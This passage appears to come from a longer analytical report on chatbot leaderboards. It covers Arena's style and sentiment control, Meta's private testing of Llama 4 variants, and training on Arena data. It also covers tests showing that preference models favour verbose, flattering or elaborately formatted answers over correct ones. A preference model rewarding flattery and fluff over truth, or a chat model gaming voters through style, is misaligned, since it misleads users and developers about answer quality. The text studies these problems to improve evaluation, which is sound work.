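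The evaluation company Artificial Analysis first gave the released Maverick 49 points on a combination of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, one fewer than GPT-4o and more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that it was not a weak model for its time, and that its low position on Arena was probably due partly to the style of its answers. The Decoder also points out that score differences between models on Arena were often marginal, so a drop of 30 places can make the gap look larger than it was.

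Without similar test results for the experimental version, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the tuning reduced its accuracy. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the published votes was baffled that users kept preferring answers which were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This is one person's impression, with no count of the errors in either model's answers. The case does document that the style changed and that Meta advertised the resulting score.

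### Choosing the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private models on the site between January and March 2025. Developers could see how each version scored and did not have to publish every result. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena and had complained that voters saw its models too rarely.

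This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the preference model. A version may win through better substance, a more appealing style, or just luck in the votes it received. Singh and colleagues' dispute with Arena has mostly been about luck.

The researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names to show how luck can help. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena correctly objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who may keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise.

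The size of the benefit is less clear. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing more versions raised the best score by 50 to 100 points, though their paper gives inconsistent figures for how many versions this took. A 100-point lead would mean winning 64% of decisive votes. Arena replies that the result depends on how much the researchers let the simulated versions differ, and that they chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena calculates that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of the time, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived.

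New votes remove luck but not the effect of style. If one version scores higher because it uses more bold text and emojis, the next 2,000 voters will probably like them too. Singh and colleagues note that the final candidates in a model's development tend to perform similarly overall but have different strengths. If they differ more in style than in knowledge, choosing between them by votes will select mainly for style, as in the earlier illustration where answers varied little in substance. This is an inference, since Meta has not published its 27 versions' answers or their scores on other tests.

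Willison makes a related criticism of Arena, which stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release publicly. He says this skips over the more interesting problem, which is that a developer who can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner has a strong incentive to tune them for the leaderboard. Arena's rule also hadn't always held, since the score Meta advertised for Maverick came from a version it had not released.

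### Training on Arena's questions and answers

Developers whose models appear on Arena also see what its users ask, and the largest developers see the most. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) together received about 30%. To test how useful the data is, they gave three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model the same amount of training but varied the share of examples that came from Arena.

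| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard is the 500-question test that Feuer and colleagues studied. Here, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from a Llama model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score barely changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena's kind of question without getting better in general. Arena objects that the experiment used a model judge and a fixed list of questions, so it doesn't show how much human votes would change. The objection is fair, especially because Feuer and colleagues found that model judges' verdicts on this test closely track their opinions of style.

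It is also unclear what the model learned. It may have learned a style that GPT-4o prefers, and Li, Zhou and colleagues had already shown that instructions alone can shift such scores. But Arena's users ask many questions about programming, mathematics and puzzles, so the model may have become better at answering those. It may also have seen some of the questions before. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. MMLU's multiple-choice questions would not measure most of these improvements.

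Substance, as measured by MMLU, therefore stayed roughly flat. The copy trained on the most Arena data scored 0.6 points lower than the copy with none, but higher than the copy in between, so the model's knowledge did not decline steadily with more Arena data. Separating style from skill would require checking whether the Arena-Hard answers became more correct, or having judges compare the answers after they were all rewritten in the same style.

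## Whether style can be separated from substance in scores and rewards

Arena's style control adjusts for features such as length when the site turns votes into scores, without changing the votes themselves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time.

### How style control works

The original version counts tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it calculates the relative difference between the two answers:

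z = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. The normalized difference between 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, but between 520 and 500 it is only 0.02. The formula is cruder for formatting, because if one answer has no headings, z is 1 whether the other has one heading or thirty.

LMSYS rescales these differences to make the features comparable and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

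P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The software then searches for the model strengths and the four style weights (γ₁ to γ₄) that together make the actual votes most likely. It can separate strength from style because each model's answers vary in style. If a model beats the same rivals more often when its answer is longer, the weight for length goes up.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
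|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins about 56% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins less than 51% of the time. Lists look more important when the formula leaves out length, probably mostly because answers with lists tend to be longer.

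Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against model B, a log-odds gap of 0.405. If A's longer answers contribute 0.25 to this gap, 0.155 remains. A would then win only about 54% of votes between equally long answers, and its lead would shrink from 70 Elo points to about 27.

### Which models rose and fell

The models in the 2024 analysis are long superseded, but their changes in rank show how much the adjustment can matter.

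| Model | Rank before | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell from a shared sixth place to well below the much larger models they had tied with. Critics of the votes would expect this if small models were making up for weaker answers with length and layout. But the top of the table didn't change, so style can't have been the main reason for ChatGPT-4o's lead. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

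Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, found similar effects among different users in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The report describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where people occasionally compare the next reply from their current model with one from another model. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

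Scale AI also had a case where the adjustment seems clearly fair. OpenAI's o3 often answered Scale's application in plain text, without the formatting codes that the application could display. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but including the other adjustments returned it to ninth.

### Emojis and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and called the result sentiment control. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

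| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Very positive tone | +0.029 | +0.042 |

The weight for length was 0.238, still far larger than any other. Emojis had almost no independent effect, which counts against Surge AI's claim that adding them is one of the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. The weights for cheerful tone were positive but small. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of the raw votes, but a rough conversion of the weights suggests that tone alone would produce a win rate below 55%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from cheerful answers being longer, or from better models writing more cheerfully.

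When Chen and colleagues applied sentiment control, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Maverick's fall suggests that the earlier adjustment for length and formatting did not account for all of the model's stylistic appeal to voters.

### What Arena shows by default

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The style-controlled version is now the default for text, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores. Chiang and Angelopoulos had once resisted making it the default.

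Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site made an exception for search in August 2025. It made the unadjusted ranking the default there because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This supports the objection that one adjustment can't suit every kind of request. The changelog doesn't mention adding tone or emojis to the text default, but LMArena has released the code that adds such features to the ranking, so developers and researchers can test other choices.

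### Removing too much

Style control relies on votes that people happened to cast rather than an experiment, so it can attribute the effect of better content to length. Comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose someone asks why their car won't start, and one answer is longer because it mentions a second likely cause. If voters choose that answer because of the second cause, the formula attributes their preference to length and removes that effect from the model's score.

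PRISM's ratings suggest that the error could be large, because the effect of length was only a third as big when participants compared two answers from the same model. If Arena's weight for length is exaggerated to the same degree, style accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.405 gap in the earlier example, not 0.25, and the adjusted win rate would be about 58% instead of 54%. This is only an illustration, since Arena's voters and questions differ from PRISM's.

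The method is safer for features that can't help the reader. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left. It added a term to the formula to correct for this bias. An answer isn't better for being on the left, so the correction is unlikely to remove real differences in quality.

Adjusting scores for loading time is more doubtful. Scale AI found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, and suspects that they associate a wait with more thorough work. They may be right, since versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering took longer and did better than the ordinary versions on difficult questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, which may have removed some credit for better answers.

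Preference models have the same problem. In the earlier best-of-16 illustration, the reward is substance plus b times style. A developer who doesn't know b might measure how much the reward rises with style and subtract that amount. But if substance and style have a correlation of ρ, the measured rise is b + ρ, because stylish answers also tend to be better. The corrected reward becomes

substance − ρ × style

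and selecting the best of 16 answers improves substance by 1.77 × √(1 − ρ²).

| Weight of style (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Gain in substance, uncorrected | Gain in substance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.53 |

Correcting for style makes the selected answers worse when style has a modest weight and good answers tend to be well presented. It helps when style has a large weight or has little to do with quality. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell whether the correction will help.

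Defenders of style control can reply that publishing both rankings lets readers see how much the adjustment matters. LMSYS also planned randomized trials, which could compare votes on the same answer with and without headings. This would measure the effect of headings on votes much more cleanly, but it wouldn't show whether they helped anyone understand the answer, which is what defenders of good presentation care about. A trial could test understanding directly by asking people questions about what they had read.

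### What the counts miss

The four explanations of why ice floats have no headings, lists, bold text or emojis. The persuasive, ornate and funny versions are 32, 29 and 35 words long, so style control would treat them as nearly identical, although they differ in rhetoric and wit. The plain version is shorter, at 19 words, but style control would make about the same adjustment when comparing it with each of the others.

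Controlling for sentiment doesn't control for humor or confidence. The sentiment instructions put sarcasm in the "very negative" category along with anger, so a dry joke could be labeled "very negative" and a silly one "very positive". Neither label shows whether the joke was funny. A calm, confident answer would probably be labeled neutral, as would a hesitant one.

In principle, the formula can include any feature that someone can label, and LMSYS suggests having a model extract the features automatically. LMArena has said it wants to break preferences down into components such as tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. Confidence would be a good next candidate because it consistently predicts people's choices. Persuasiveness would be harder, because if the label didn't distinguish good reasons from forceful wording, the formula would remove the effect of both. Humour would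 need a much larger sample of funny answers and a labelling model whose ratings of what is funny resembled the voters'.

Correcting scores for a fixed list of style features also gives developers an incentive to make answers appealing in other ways. If length and bold text no longer raise a score, a warmer or more assertive tone might.

### Remedies for model judges

Dubois and colleagues' length correction for AlpacaEval works much like style control, with a different measure of length:

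tanh((length of A − length of B) / typical difference in length)

The tanh function levels off, so an enormously long answer gets little more adjustment than a very long one. Unlike Arena's measure, this one treats 20 extra tokens the same in short and long answers. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The gap between GPT-4's scores when told to be concise and when told to be detailed shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 10. The correction costs almost nothing because it needs no new verdicts, but it risks removing credit for useful detail and doesn't adjust for any aspect of style other than length.

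Another approach is to have a model rewrite both answers in the same neutral style before anyone judges them. This could remove flattery, ornament and a commanding tone as well as formatting, without a separate measure of each. It should work best on factual questions, where the rewritten versions can keep every claim. With a wedding toast, it would remove much of what the user wanted.

Neutral rewriting also has to leave mistakes uncorrected. The rewriting model could help a worse answer by correcting a wrong date or harm a better one by dropping a warning, so someone would have to compare a sample of claims before and after. Rewriting would not help much with the explanations that misled Cai and colleagues' judges, because the plain version would still contain the invented reasons. It would also keep a false statement that an expert has checked the work. Warning judges about persuasion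 takes less work, but had uneven results.

Scoring correctness and manner separately leaves style in the answer but is meant to keep it from affecting the correctness score. Wu and Aji's results suggest that this works better with model judges than with people. A developer still has to decide how much each score should count, but the weighting is then written down, as Feuer and colleagues recommend.

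The surest protection is to check answers against known solutions, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded actual correctness. Elegant comments don't help a program pass thorough tests. But this works only where there is a reliable answer or test, and it gives no credit for clarity. Debate can help human judges with some other questions, but it requires producing and reading two sets of arguments.

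### Testing and retraining preference models

Preference models need tests that put style and correctness in conflict. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built one, *RM-Bench*, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each question has a correct answer and an incorrect one, both written in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Of the nine comparisons this gives, three have answers in the same style, three have a correct answer in the more elaborate style, and three have an incorrect answer in the more elaborate style.

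The best preference model tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in 74.7% of the comparisons with matching styles. Its accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct answer was more elaborate and fell to 46.6%, slightly less than half, when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. On the Bradley–Terry scale, correctness was worth about 1.08 and the more elaborate style about 1.1, so style affected this model's choices about as much as correctness did.

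This is some of the clearest evidence that a preference model can favor style over truth. The evidence is limited because many of the errors were subtle, a detailed answer contains more information than a short one, and the model dates from 2024. Skywork's best 2025 successor averaged more than 90% over all nine comparisons, so developers can greatly reduce the weakness, at least on a public test they know about.

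*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, tests length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, which are closer to rhetoric. The researchers created versions of answers with one of these features exaggerated, then had people and preference models choose between the answers in each pair. The preference models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. In the existing training data, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong preference model (+0.36).

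Human choices therefore can't fully explain the models' preferences. The models may have picked up weak patterns in those choices and amplified them. To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled as the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general test of preference models stayed about the same.

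This is a modest success, since the models still disagreed with people on nearly a third of the pairs. Each new feature also needs its own training examples, and the training can overcorrect. A model trained to mark down vagueness might penalize an answer that honestly says the evidence is mixed, and one trained to mark down jargon might misjudge answers written for specialists.

These corrections may matter more as preference models spread from training into public rankings. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which ranks models using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. Without correction, such a reward model could learn voters' preference for longer answers.

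### Whose taste is being removed

A style weight is an average over everyone who voted. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue in *Personalized Benchmarking* that such averages fit few people. They took 115 users with at least 25 votes each from the 13,383 users in a 2023 Arena dataset, ranked models separately using each person's votes, and compared these rankings with the overall one.

Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation across users of 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for choosing a model.

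That conclusion is too strong. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 can't come from people's taste. It more likely comes from too little data. Each user had asked an average of 59 different questions, and there were 20 models to rank. If a model has won its only two battles, the Bradley–Terry model puts no limit on its estimated strength.

Even the 0.43 figure partly reflects chance. Suppose the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 120 Elo points, and someone with perfectly average taste votes 59 times. By a rough calculation, that person's ranking would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.6. With 25 votes, the correlation would be below 0.5. A useful check would be to split each user's votes in half and compute a ranking from each half. If the user has a real personal taste, the two rankings should resemble each other more than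 they resemble the overall ranking.

Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence that the differences are real. They predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their questions, with 35% less error than when they assigned every user the average. But they tested this on only 18 users, and chose the predictor's design by its performance on those same users. They also measured style only in the questions, so the study doesn't show that people who write playfully want playful answers.

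They suggest publishing separate rankings for different types of user, such as people who ask formal technical questions and people who explore creative topics. This could help with style too, if each group had its own weights. Separate rankings would need many more votes per group, and the voters would still have to resemble the people who use the ranking. Scale AI reports that 88.6% of its users have a college degree and that their median age is 31.

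PRISM gives a better idea of how much people differ on length, with about 9% of participants apparently preferring shorter answers. A ranking adjusted for length suits people who don't care about it. People who prefer short answers would be better served by a ranking that gave such answers extra credit, while the unadjusted ranking may already suit those who value long explanations.
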